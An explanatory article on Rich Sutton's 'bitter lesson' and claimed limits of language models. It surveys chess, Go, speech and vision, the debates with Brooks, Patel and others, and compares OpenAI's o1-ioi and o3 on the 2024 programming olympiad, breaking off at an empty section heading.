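# The bitter lesson and predictions about what language models cannot do

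## What is the bitter lesson?

The bitter lesson is a claim about the history of artificial intelligence (AI) that the computer scientist Rich Sutton made in a short essay dated 13 March 2019. Sutton argued that, in the long run, general methods outperform methods that researchers build from human expertise. General methods contain little knowledge of any one task and improve with more computation. Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers prefer the approach that keeps losing.

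The essay is older than ChatGPT and does not mention language models, and Sutton has since doubted that they are a good example of the lesson. But people now cite it mostly in arguments about them. Language models have used enormous amounts of computation, and critics keep predicting that they will fail at particular tasks.

### Language models, compute and benchmarks

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes, for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Repeatedly picking one and adding it to the text produces a sentence, an essay or a piece of software. A neural network does the calculation. It consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. Programmers don't set the weights by hand. Instead, during training, an algorithm compares the network's prediction with the word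 that came next and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey for policymakers by more than 100 experts, this first stage of training, called pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model or produce its answers, measured in single arithmetic operations. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's article *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, which summarizes the report.

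After pre-training, developers usually continue training the model on narrower material. Fine-tuning uses data chosen for a particular purpose; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs and receives a reward for good results, which makes similar outputs more likely. Software can check the answers in much of mathematics and programming, so no human has to judge them. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer, which uses more compute each time the model runs.

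Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is saturated when the good systems all score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. It is contaminated when the test questions or their answers were in the training data, in which case a high score may reflect little more than memorization.

### The argument of the essay

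*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Over the few years that a research project lasts, the available compute looks roughly constant, so adding human knowledge is one of the only ways to make a program better. Over a slightly longer period, much more compute becomes available. If the price halves every two years, for example, the same budget buys 32 times as much computation after ten years. Methods that can turn the extra computation into better results improve without any new ideas about the subject, and they gain much more than methods whose quality depends on what experts managed to write down.

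Sutton names search and learning as two methods that seem to scale without limit. Search means generating possible actions and working out their consequences, so with more compute a program can consider more possibilities or look further ahead. Learning means adjusting a program's internal numbers using examples or the results of its own attempts, so with more compute it can learn from more experience and store what it learns in a larger network.

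The historical part of the argument consists of four observations. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs. This always helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even holds up further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposing approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

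Sutton would expect an expert-built system to be ahead at an early stage, so its lead today is not evidence against the lesson. *The value of conceptual knowledge* (2025) presents a formal model with a similar pattern, in which prior concepts make up for scarce data, and their value first rises and then vanishes as data become abundant. Sutton goes further and argues that expert knowledge can do harm, because time spent on it is not spent on scaling and because it complicates a method in ways that make extra compute harder to use.

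"Always" is a strong word, because Sutton's essay reviews four fields, all of which he picked. The essay gives no count of fields where expert knowledge stayed ahead.

### Chess, Go, speech and vision

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and estimates how good the resulting positions are. Human knowledge went mainly into the estimates. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second, and Sutton recalls that researchers who had worked on the special structure of chess were dismayed when "brute force" won. But the writer Michael Nielsen points out in notes on the essay that Deep Blue judged positions by roughly 8,000 features, many of them taken from expert analysis. One feature, the value of a rook behind a pawn that might soon capture something, mattered in the second game of the match. Campbell, Hoane and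 Hsu (2001), who built the machine, list a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games among the reasons for its success. Deep Blue shows that massive search could beat programs that searched less, but because it also relied on human knowledge, it doesn't show that search beats knowledge.

Twenty years later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave their program AlphaZero the rules of chess and nothing else about the game. Its neural network took in a position and produced a probability for each move and an expected result. The program played against itself, and training moved the network's outputs closer to the moves selected by search and the results of the games. After four hours, with 5,000 specialised chips generating games, it had passed Stockfish, then a leading engine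 with handcrafted evaluation. The fully trained version lost none of 100 games against Stockfish, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. In 2024, the Stockfish developers removed the last of their engine's handcrafted evaluation in version 16.1, which uses only neural networks to evaluate positions.

Computers took longer to master Go. After one move by each side there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go, so looking ahead soon becomes impractical, and early developers tried to replace search with human understanding of the game. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) recounts how they struggled to find a workable formula for evaluating the board. In December 2014, *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) reported that nobody had yet found good rules of thumb for telling who was winning, and put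 the best programs at the level of very strong amateurs. Those programs already relied on Monte Carlo tree search, the source of most progress since 2006. In its basic form, this method plays random moves to the end of the game many times and prefers the moves that led to more wins, which requires no expert judgement. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this search with a network that proposed moves, another that estimated the winner, and reinforcement learning. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one.

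*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) estimates how much computing power contributed to progress in chess and Go, using records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and Go programs since 1990. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go, a lead large enough to take about four points in five from the weaker player. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in strength in chess, but only 49% in Go. Even these shares may overstate the role of computing power, because algorithms improved over the same decades as machines got faster, and a simple regression attributes to computing power the effects of whatever rose alongside it. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess program would have reached Kasparov's level on a 1994 personal computer. None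 of this contradicts Sutton, who writes that the extra computing power helped once researchers had also found a way to use it well, but it is easy to overlook that finding the way took years of skilled work.

In speech recognition, the built-in knowledge was linguistic. A study group recommended in 1971 that programs draw on six levels of knowledge, from acoustics up to meaning. Hearsay, a system at Carnegie Mellon University, accordingly divided the work among specialized modules. The rival approach, the hidden Markov model, treated speech as the output of a chain of hidden states, such as the successive sounds in a word. It used recordings to estimate how likely each state was to follow another and to produce a given sound. The Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* credits James and Janet Baker with using this model instead of traditional rules in their 1974 Dragon system.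 Such statistical methods came to dominate the field, and from about 2010 deep neural networks took over part of their work.

Huang, Baker and Reddy write in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* that the experts' six levels survived as nested layers of one large statistical model, with learned numbers replacing their contents. They also report that for some thirty years researchers improved results by reworking the raw sound into better features, although this threw some information away. With deep learning, researchers went back to more basic representations and let the network find its own features. The reworking that had once helped had become an obstacle, much as in Sutton's third observation.

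Computer vision is one of Sutton's examples. Early programs looked for edges, for "generalized cylinders" (solid shapes formed by moving a cross-section along an axis), or for SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of small, distinctive patches of an image. Deep networks replaced all of these and kept only a few built-in assumptions. The main one is convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position because a cat in the left corner looks like a cat in the right. Deep networks use much less human knowledge about images than the early programs did, but they still use some. Nielsen objects that the best image networks have long used quite a number of ideas like convolution.

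### What Sutton did not claim

Sutton says general methods win "ultimately" but doesn't say when. Nielsen asks whether that means five years, twenty or a hundred, since someone choosing a method for the next decade needs to know. Nielsen also guesses, without giving evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue if anyone had tried it in 1997. So even if the lesson is true, an expert-built system could still be the right choice at the time.

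Sutton asks for methods that can discover things for themselves. Somebody has to invent those methods, and more computing power doesn't help a method that can't use it. The lesson is therefore not the same as the slogan "Scale Is All You Need", which, according to *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), became a popular belief after the essay.

Sutton's essay compares methods of building systems. The most common misreading is that it says a general system will beat a specialised one. AlphaZero's method was general, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each of three games, and as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes, a network trained on shogi (Japanese chess) cannot play Go well. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) accept the bitter lesson and build on this distinction between general methods and general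 systems. They expect that designers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts how proteins fold, but that the system will still do better if it works only on proteins.

Results in chess support them so far. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, plays only chess and still wins engine championships. It learned to evaluate positions by training on hundreds of billions of them, but its developers still design some of the inputs, most recently features for pairs of pawns. *ChessArena* tested more than 13 language models from 2025, and none could beat an engine set to the level of a human amateur. Newer models may well do better. Evidence against Sutton would be a system that leads because of hand-written knowledge and keeps its lead as compute grows. An engine that learned to play doesn't provide that evidence by beating a chatbot.

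### Four kinds of specialisation

"Specialised" can mean several things, which comparisons of AI products tend not to distinguish. A purpose-built system is one whose rules, training data, sources or procedure were designed for one task or profession, and the bitter lesson applies differently to each of these.

Sutton is mainly criticising hand-written rules. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) describes how formal grammars and projects such as FrameNet, in which people labelled the meanings of sentences by hand, grew only in proportion to human effort, and how annotators were slow, expensive and inconsistent.

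Fine-tuning a model on a field's data is a form of learning, which Sutton counts among the methods that win. *ChessArena* fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on chess and brought its performance close to that of much larger reasoning models. A fine-tuned model can still fall behind a newer general model if the newer one has learned more than fine-tuning added to the older one.

Retrieval gives a model documents from a field's own sources, such as current statutes or drug labels, before it answers. The specialist part is this collection of documents, which supplies facts that the model never learned or that have changed since training. More compute alone does not supply facts such as a court ruling from last week. A general model with access to the same collection has the same advantage.

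Hand-designed procedures are fixed steps that developers put around a model, such as drafting a diagnosis, listing the alternatives, and checking each one before answering. Software that carries out these steps, or gives the model tools and memory, is called a scaffold. Hand-designed procedures most resemble the old rules because they often encode what Sutton calls "how we think we think". A better model may need fewer of them.

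Commercial systems often add some combination of data, documents and procedures to a general model built by someone else. When such a system outperforms a plain chatbot, we can't tell from that result alone which addition caused the improvement. To find out, we would have to run the same underlying model with and without each one.

### Three forms of a claimed limit

A claimed limit is a statement that language models cannot do some task, or will not do it by a given date. Suppose a newspaper's puzzle editor says, "Language models cannot write a cryptic crossword good enough to print." The editor might mean any of three things.

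If the editor means "never", one crossword good enough to print refutes the claim, and no number of bad ones can establish it. The editor needs a philosophical or mathematical argument that covers models of every size and every kind of training, such as an argument that a fair clue depends on something no machine could have.

"Not with this architecture" is a claim about a mechanism. The editor might argue that a model writes one piece of text at a time and cannot take back an early word when a later one fails to fit across it. If so, the puzzles should go wrong more at the crossing letters than in the clues, and larger models of the same design should go wrong in the same place. An experiment can check both predictions. Whoever makes the claim also has to decide beforehand whether a model that writes a short program to fill the grid has succeeded. Real claims of this form have a mixed record.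 Huang, Baker and Reddy recall that AI experts doubted whether anything as simple as a Markov process could represent the higher levels of language, but it turned out to do so well enough for speech recognition. Goldfeder and colleagues currently claim that the errors of models that write piece by piece grow exponentially with the length of the output.

A forecast that no language model will write a crossword "fit to print" before 2030 needs neither a proof nor a mechanism. The relevant evidence is how quickly crosswords have improved from one model to the next, what further improvement would cost and whether anybody is trying. A failure today is weak evidence, especially if nobody put much effort into getting the model's best work. The forecast also needs a judge and a standard for "fit to print", and it could come true simply because no laboratory cared about crosswords. In 1997 the astrophysicist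 Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it "may be a hundred years" before a computer beat humans at Go, perhaps longer (quoted by Thompson and colleagues). A computer beat Lee Sedol nineteen years later. Hut's statement isn't strictly false because he said "may", which is a good reason to put a probability on such a forecast.

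## Why would general methods overtake expert knowledge?

Sutton argues that general methods overtake expert knowledge because computation keeps getting cheaper, which improves those methods but not an expert's rules. A calculation with invented numbers shows what this argument requires and how little it helps us predict when general methods will pull ahead.

### A race between two error rates

Suppose a purpose-built system gets 20% of cases wrong and never improves. A general system starts at 60%, and its error falls as a power of compute. With C times the original compute,

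error = 60% × C^(−0.3).

Each tenfold increase in compute then halves the error rate. To match the expert system, the general system must cut its error rate to a third of its starting value, which takes 3^(1/0.3), or about 39 times the compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, the error rate falls to 40% after one year and 26% after two, and the general system catches up after 2.6 years.

Small changes to the assumptions shift that date a lot. One is to add an error floor, which is error that no amount of compute removes, perhaps because the training data lack some of the facts. With a floor of 25%, the formula becomes 25% + 35% × C^(−0.3), so the error never falls to 20%.

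| Change to the assumptions | Compute needed | Years until they cross |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 times | 2.6 |
| Exponent of −0.1 | 59,000 times | 7.9 |
| Compute only doubles each year | 39 times | 5.3 |
| Purpose-built system starts at 10% | 390 times | 4.3 |
| Error floor of 15% | 1,500 times | 5.3 |
| Error floor of 25% | – | never |
| Purpose-built system improves with the same exponent | – | never |

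The last row matters a lot for real products. A constant error is a reasonable assumption for hand-written rules, but the error of a specialised system that learns, such as a chess engine whose developers train it on more positions every year, also falls. If it falls as steeply as the general system's error, the ratio between the two stays at three to one.

Early results can also be misleading. After two years, the general system with the exponent of −0.1 has an error of about 45%, while the one with the 25% floor has an error of about 40%. The system with the floor stays ahead for more than five years, but only the other one eventually overtakes the purpose-built system.

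The lesson alone doesn't tell us when general methods will overtake expert knowledge. To predict that for a particular task, we would need that task's exponent, floor, growth of compute and rival's rate of improvement, and usually we have a curve for something else. *Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* (2020) discusses OpenAI's measurements of large models, in which each equal drop in loss took about ten times as much compute and data. Loss is a penalty for giving a low probability to the word that came next. As the essay points out, we don't really know how it relates to things people care about, such as the quality of a translation.

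### What generality costs

The calculation assumes that the general system can find a good solution at all, which isn't obvious. An expert's design rules out most bad solutions in advance. A general learner has to choose from a much larger set, so one might expect it to need much more data.

It doesn't, provided that new cases resemble the training data. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, explain why with a standard argument about description length. Imagine that learning means choosing a rule, and that we write every rule down as a string of bits in some language. At most 2^k rules can have descriptions of k bits or fewer, so short rules are scarce, and a short rule that fits many examples is unlikely to do so by luck. The learner takes the shortest rule that fits all n of its training examples. If the true rule takes L bits, then with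 probability at least 1 − δ the learner's error on new examples of the same kind is at most

(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

This formula includes the length of the right rule but not the number of rules the language can express. Suppose an expert's language needs 1,000 bits for the true rule and there are 100,000 examples. Then, with 99% confidence, the error is below 0.7%. Suppose a more general language can express far more rules, but needs at most twice as many bits for any rule the expert could have written. The limit on the error rises to at most 1.4%, and doubling the number of examples brings it back down, so the general language needs at most twice as many examples for the same guarantee. The increase can be much smaller. If we make a finite collection of rules a million times larger and give every rule a description of equal length, each description grows by only 20 bits.

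Yang and colleagues call this the "sweet lesson". It gives Sutton's view some theoretical support, though needing more data by a constant factor is a minor problem only for someone who can get it. A hospital with 300 patients who have a rare disease can't easily double that number. The argument is also only about the number of examples needed. It leaves out the computation needed to find the shortest rule, and real training only approximates that search.

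The gap is larger on unfamiliar data. Two rules can agree on every training example and disagree elsewhere, and the learner will adopt the shorter one even if it is a shortcut. Yang and colleagues demonstrate this with problems that break into nested steps, such as doubling 2, squaring the result and adding 1. An ordinary model writes all its intermediate work into one growing text and has access to all of it. An intermediate value in that text may happen to equal the final answer throughout training, so the model can learn to copy it. Yang and colleagues' recursive model starts a fresh text for each subproblem, has access only to that text while solving it, and passes back only the answer.

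The ordinary model matched the recursive model on problems like those in training once it had enough examples. But its accuracy collapsed on problems only slightly longer, while the recursive model stayed accurate on much longer ones. The ordinary model could represent the correct rule, but training led it to a different one.

Hiding irrelevant text was a human design choice, and it helped in a way that more data of the same kind would not have. But it builds in no knowledge of arithmetic, so Sutton could accept it as a better general method. Its success is still evidence against the cruder view that a broad enough model needs no structure.

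Dalla Riva (2026) derives a similar limit in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* by working out which differences in the world a model must track to predict its training text as well as possible. The model needs to track only the differences that change the probable next word somewhere in that text. If two plants always turn up in the same sentences, a model loses nothing by treating them as one plant, even if one of them is poisonous. On this account, further training can make the model distinguish them, but a longer prompt can't. Dalla Riva checked the theory on very small models, with languages standing in for states of the world and translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* among the texts. These tests don't show how often large models merge things they should keep apart.

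### Specialised parts in small models

If a general design loses so little performance on familiar data, it should do nearly as well as a tailored one on each kind of text. Teney, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) by training more than 6,000 small models. They changed the activation function, the simple curve that each unit of a network applies to its input. In a warm-up phase, training on one dataset adjusted the shape of two such curves. They then froze the curves, put them into new models and trained those from scratch, so only 128 numbers carried over from the warm-up.

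The tailored curves beat the standard ones on all seven datasets, which covered ordinary prose, children's stories, Shakespeare, two programming languages and school mathematics. Curves tailored to mathematics did worse than the standard ones on prose and code. Tailoring helped more on narrower tasks, raising accuracy by 1.3% in models trained on every type of mathematics question and by 3.5% to 7.5% in models trained on a single type. When the researchers scrambled the order of the text during the warm-up, the resulting curves worked very poorly, so the useful ones must have captured something about the structure of the text beyond how often each word occurs.

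These models had between 40 and 120 million weights, tiny by current standards, and the study mostly measured how well they predicted text, not how well they did useful work. The gain in mathematics persisted in somewhat deeper models with more training data. Teney and colleagues leave open whether the gains on language would persist in large models. In terms of the calculation above, they found a lower error for the specialist at the left-hand end of the curve, but we don't know the exponents.

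Training found the curve that suits Shakespeare, without anyone working it out beforehand. The result therefore counts against the idea that one architecture is best for everything, but much less against Sutton's view, since he objects to knowledge that experts build in by hand.

### Brooks: the human work has moved

About a week after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that learning systems still relied on human ingenuity, but in a different place. People designed the convolution in image networks and chose the architecture and training procedure for each problem. Brooks also discussed a network that misread a stop sign with bits of tape on it as a speed limit sign, an error he blamed on its poor handling of colour. The proposed remedy was a bigger training set, in which people's labels would encode the missing knowledge. Brooks called this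 "sleight of hand" and wanted researchers to count the total cost of a solution, including labour, electricity and special-purpose chips.

Brooks's argument has mostly not held up for architecture. Teney and colleagues describe how, over the past decade, the field converged on a few designs, above all the transformer, the network behind most language models. Inventing the transformer took human ingenuity, but the same design handles prose, code and mathematics, so that work serves an enormous number of tasks, whereas Deep Blue's thousands of chess features were useful only for chess. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview from Sequoia Capital, Sutton says that AI does need "fancy algorithms", as long as they scale with computation.

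Brooks has a stronger case on data. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, observes that Sutton's essay covers the knowledge of the researchers who build a system, but not that of the people who produced its training material. Developers now select training data to raise scores on particular benchmarks. Rogers thinks this resembles the old practice of writing hundreds of rules, except that developers now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern. I think the comparison is partly right. Examples and rules both carry human knowledge, but a network can learn things from examples that nobody could have stated as a rule, which is the advantage Sutton cares about.

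Sutton and Brooks don't really contradict each other on cost. Sutton compares how well methods perform once computation is plentiful, while Brooks asks what they cost today. Brooks complained in 2019 that large training runs were already beyond the reach of individuals and even big university departments, and an organisation with a small budget has good reason to listen to him.

### Scarce data and finite text

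The machine-learning researcher Max Welling objected to Sutton that where data are scarce, a system still needs a human-built model of the problem. *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI* (2025) similarly argues that in everyday work, someone with a modest amount of data and no large computing cluster is better off with classical statistics, and someone who can write down a problem's exact logical requirements should give them to a program that solves logical constraints.

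Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer as saying that some problems in physics, such as lattice field theory (the simulation of quantum fields on a grid of points), are almost hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable when the designers enforce the known symmetries. DeepMind's Danilo Rezende agreed, and suggested that the bitter lesson applies more in fields where expert knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

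I find Rezende's distinction convincing. A symmetry of physics is exact, so a network loses nothing by respecting it, but the value of a rook behind a pawn is a rule of thumb that stronger play may show to be wrong. Most of the knowledge in Sutton's examples consists of such rules of thumb. For fields with little data, Sutton's defenders can reply that the shortage may be temporary, or that a model can transfer what it learned from plentiful data elsewhere. How well that transfer works has to be tested in each field.

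Language models face a different kind of scarcity, because people have written only so much text. Rogers points out that a chess or Go program can generate as many games as it needs, choose which positions to learn from, and get equally reliable information from each. But people have to write the text that language models learn from, and its quality depends on their motives. If compute keeps growing and the supply of good text doesn't, the shortage could act like the error floor in the calculation.

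Developers hope to get around this with synthetic data, meaning text or simulated experience that programs produce. Rogers doubts that synthetic text can do this, since the model that writes it learned from people. Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake". His former student Khurram Javed argues in the Sequoia Capital interview that human expertise remains the bottleneck because someone has to decide which synthetic data are good. To teach a drone to navigate by echoes like a bat, for example, experts would first have to work out what the right data look like. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that several self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulation and then adjusted to the real world, apparently successfully. Javed asked in reply how many engineers it took to build and repair the simulator.

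Their objection is weaker in mathematics and programming, where a model can learn from those of its own attempts that pass an automatic check, without anyone writing a solution for it to copy. People still choose the problems and write many of the tests.

### Can "in the long run" be wrong?

Taken as a slogan, the bitter lesson can't be refuted, because if a general method hasn't overtaken the experts yet, a defender can always say that the long run hasn't arrived. Buchanan (2026), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026*, adds that no known law of nature requires AI to keep improving.

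The mechanism works only if performance keeps rising with compute and compute keeps growing. People can measure both, so the mechanism is easier to test than the slogan. In 2019, people already disagreed about whether compute would keep growing. Brooks cited computer architects who thought that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was going from one year to twenty. With a twenty-year doubling time, the 39-fold increase in the calculation would take over a century. Nielsen guessed that the price of computing power might still fall by a factor of a million over a few decades.

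Developers have also bought more chips. This sustains the growth, but it isn't the cause Sutton described, and it can't last at the same pace. Buchanan cites an estimate that private AI investment in the United States could exceed $100 billion a year. If chips stopped getting better or cheaper, fourfold annual growth from that level would require about $100 trillion a year after five years, close to the output of the whole world economy.

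If defenders of the bitter lesson name a task, a rival system, a measure and a date, their claim can turn out false. Without these, the lesson is useful advice about where to put research effort, but it only weakly supports any particular forecast.

### Are language models an example?

Many people treat language models as the best confirmation of the bitter lesson so far. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put this view to Sutton in *Richard Sutton*, an interview published in September 2025. Sutton replied that language models do use massive computation and improve with it "up to the limits of the Internet", but that they are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to perform better and scale further. If they do, language models will be another case of a method that relied on human knowledge being overtaken by one that didn't.

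Sutton uses "experience" to mean a continuing stream of actions, sensations and rewards. An agent does something, sees what follows, and adjusts. A language model in pre-training learns what a person wrote in a given situation, which in Sutton's view teaches it to predict people rather than the world. He also argues that it has no real goal, because predicting the next word changes nothing outside the model. On this view, without a goal there is no right or wrong thing to say, so the model has no way to detect its mistakes in ordinary operation, and its weights stay the same even when the reply it gets is surprising.

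Patel pointed out that developers already add goals through reinforcement learning, and that a model trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton thought mathematics was different because working out the consequences of known assumptions is a kind of computation, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of physical actions by trying them.

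Patel's main reply is that imitation can be the base for learning from experience. Reinforcement learning rewards success, so a system that never succeeds has very little to learn from. If a program has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct proof, it will need a billion attempts on average to earn its first reward. If imitating human proofs raises the chance to one in a hundred, it will need only a hundred. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel compares pre-trained models to fossil fuels, a necessary intermediate stage towards something better, and argues that imitation and reinforcement learning lie on a continuum. Patel also appealed to human culture. Nobody in the Arctic could work out alone how to hunt a seal and prepare it safely, so each generation copies its elders and then makes small changes. Sutton accepted the example, but regarded such copying as a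 small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals.

Sutton said that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice, though he conceded that there is no reason in principle why it has to. He speculated that researchers get psychologically locked into the approach.

In Go, imitation was a good start and later proved unnecessary, roughly as both of them would predict. AlphaGo learned from human games before it improved by playing itself, while AlphaZero used no human games and was stronger. But Go is well suited to learning from nothing, because every game has a winner, and even two players moving at random produce a usable result. Random typing almost never produces a working program. For tasks like programming, I think Patel has the better argument about where to begin, but his argument leaves open whether imitation will still be needed later.

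Someone who thinks language models are the general method will expect them to pass most claimed limits as compute grows. On Sutton's view, a claimed limit could be true of language models and some other kind of AI could still overcome it. Citing the bitter lesson against a critic of language models therefore assumes that these models are the general method, and Sutton himself is divided on that.

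Patel asked Sutton whether the lesson would still hold once millions of AIs were doing research, with their number growing along with compute. Expert labour would no longer be scarce, so hand-crafted solutions might make sense again. Sutton doubted the premise, but he too stopped short of calling the lesson a law. He described it as "an empirical observation about a particular period in history", which covered 70 years and need not apply to the next 70.

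### Sutton's work in 2026

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton says language models are a positive example of the lesson because they allowed an enormous increase in scale, but also a negative one because the supply of human text eventually limits them. He also praises them as an unexpected scientific breakthrough in the use of language, which he estimates makes up about a fifth or a quarter of intelligence.

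Sutton and Patel look closer here than they did in 2025. Sutton says prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". Javed accepts any amount of pre-training and says the big disagreement is about what happens afterwards, when developers stop the model from learning. Patel had some sympathy with that complaint. His *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or Excel, and argues that this effort makes little sense if a system that learns like a human is close. Building these environments is also the sort of displaced human labour that Brooks had complained about.

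In June 2026, Sutton argued that generative AI alone can't make real discoveries. It can still be very useful as imitation if it is faster or cheaper than what it imitates. According to The Decoder, Sutton divides discovery into variation, evaluation and selective retention: a system has to produce different options, test them, and keep using the ones that work. A language model combined with a proof checker and further training can do all three, so his claim is narrower than it may sound. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton acknowledges that current methods can handle mathematics, where the permitted steps are known, and says the missing ability is to learn a model of the world and then plan with it.

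Sutton and Javed have left Keen Technologies, the company of the video game programmer John Carmack, to found a laboratory called Oak Lab. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* quotes Sutton's view that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas. Oak Lab aims to build an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Others are pursuing related goals. Fortune (2026) reported that David Silver, Sutton's former student and a leader of the AlphaZero work, had left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, and that Jerry Tworek had left OpenAI to start Core Automation, a company with an interest in systems that learn continuously.

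The main technical obstacle for Oak Lab is catastrophic forgetting, in which updating a whole network on one new example damages what it already knew. Javed says the makers of the programming tool Cursor avoid this by collecting data from many users and updating their model on a large batch, which doesn't help someone who wants to teach their own copy something specific. Sutton's remedy is to give each weight its own step size, which controls how far one example can move it, and to have the system learn those step sizes as it goes. Most weights would barely move, so old knowledge would survive. The system also keeps adding new units with random weights, and ordinary training then shows which are useful. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk Sutton gave at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, adds a five-step process through which the agent would continually create its own abstractions.

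Brooks might call this a lot of human ingenuity. Sutton would presumably answer that none of it is about chess, language or any other subject, and that all of it should improve with more computation. No result has settled the matter yet. Javed admits that 20 watts is impossible with current technology, since storing a trillion weights in memory would probably use more than that, but hopes it will be feasible in five to ten years. Javed also expects the new approach to perform worse than existing systems before it catches up, and says this is why large laboratories with products to sell won't try it.

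## Do general models beat purpose-built systems in programming and mathematics contests?

Within about a year, newer general models have beaten older purpose-built systems in both kinds of contest. But when researchers kept the model the same, procedures designed for the contest still raised its score, sometimes by a lot. Contests are useful here because the problems are new each year, which limits contamination, and because the gold-medal cutoff provides a human standard.

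### OpenAI's o1-ioi and o3

The closest thing to a direct test is OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which compares several of the company's own models. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train one of them, o1, to write a long chain of thought before answering. It then adapted o1 for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The resulting purpose-built system, o1-ioi, had further reinforcement learning on hard programming problems and a hand-designed procedure for choosing which programs to submit. A later model, o3, had more reinforcement learning but no such procedure.

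IOI contestants have ten hours for six problems, each worth 100 points. A problem consists of several subtasks with different limits on the input, so a program that works only for small inputs can still earn some points. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem. The o1-ioi procedure had five steps:

1. OpenAI split each problem into its subtasks and made a separate problem statement for each, leaving out everything about the others.
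2. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask, or for each problem according to another passage of the paper.
3. The model also wrote programs that generated random test inputs, and others that checked whether an input obeyed the rules of the subtask. An input counted as valid if at least 75% of the checkers accepted it. Candidates that gave identical outputs on all 256 test inputs went into the same cluster.
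4. Software scored each candidate using a learned estimate of its quality, its errors on the generated inputs and its failures on the contest's public tests. A cluster's score was the average for its members, minus a penalty for each program already submitted from it. OpenAI tuned the penalties on problems from earlier years.
5. The system submitted the best program from the best cluster, rotating through the subtasks from the hardest down. Once it had solved an easier subtask, it discarded candidates for harder ones that gave different answers on the easier inputs.

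OpenAI gave o3 the whole problem, had it write 1,024 programs, and submitted the 50 that took the most computation to produce.

The table shows the results, together with ratings from simulated contests on CodeForces, a website for competitive programmers.

| System | CodeForces rating | IOI 2024 score with 50 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | – |
| o1-ioi without the procedure | 1807 | 156 (random choice) |
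| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail public tests | 2092 | – |
| o1-ioi with the full procedure | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

On CodeForces, the simplest part of the procedure, rejecting programs that failed the public tests, added 285 rating points, and the rest added another 122. At the olympiad, the procedure gained 57 points over choosing submissions at random, which still left o1-ioi far below the gold threshold of about 360. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem and dropped the selection step, the score rose to 362.14. The model had therefore written programs good enough for a gold medal, but the procedure mostly failed to select them.

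When o3 couldn't easily verify a solution, it often wrote a second, brute-force program that tried every possibility. Such a program is too slow for the real inputs but hard to get wrong. The model then ran both programs on small inputs and compared their outputs. In OpenAI's example, the inputs were random strings of up to four letters, each an "a" or a "b". OpenAI says that nobody designed this strategy and that it emerged from reinforcement learning, which is plausible because a model that catches its mistakes earns more reward. But OpenAI gives no score for o3 without this strategy, so we don't know how much it helped.

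The comparison doesn't show that general training beats specialisation, because o3 differed from o1-ioi in more than the missing procedure. It had more training overall, and the version that attempted the olympiad problems was newer than the one tested on CodeForces and had more recent data. It also attempted the problems after the contest, while o1-ioi competed live. OpenAI reports that the contest took place after o3's training data ended and that a search found none of the problems in the data, but the company was testing its own product. To separate the causes, OpenAI would have had to run o3 with o1-ioi's procedure and o1-ioi with o3's simple rule.

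### Different procedures with the same model

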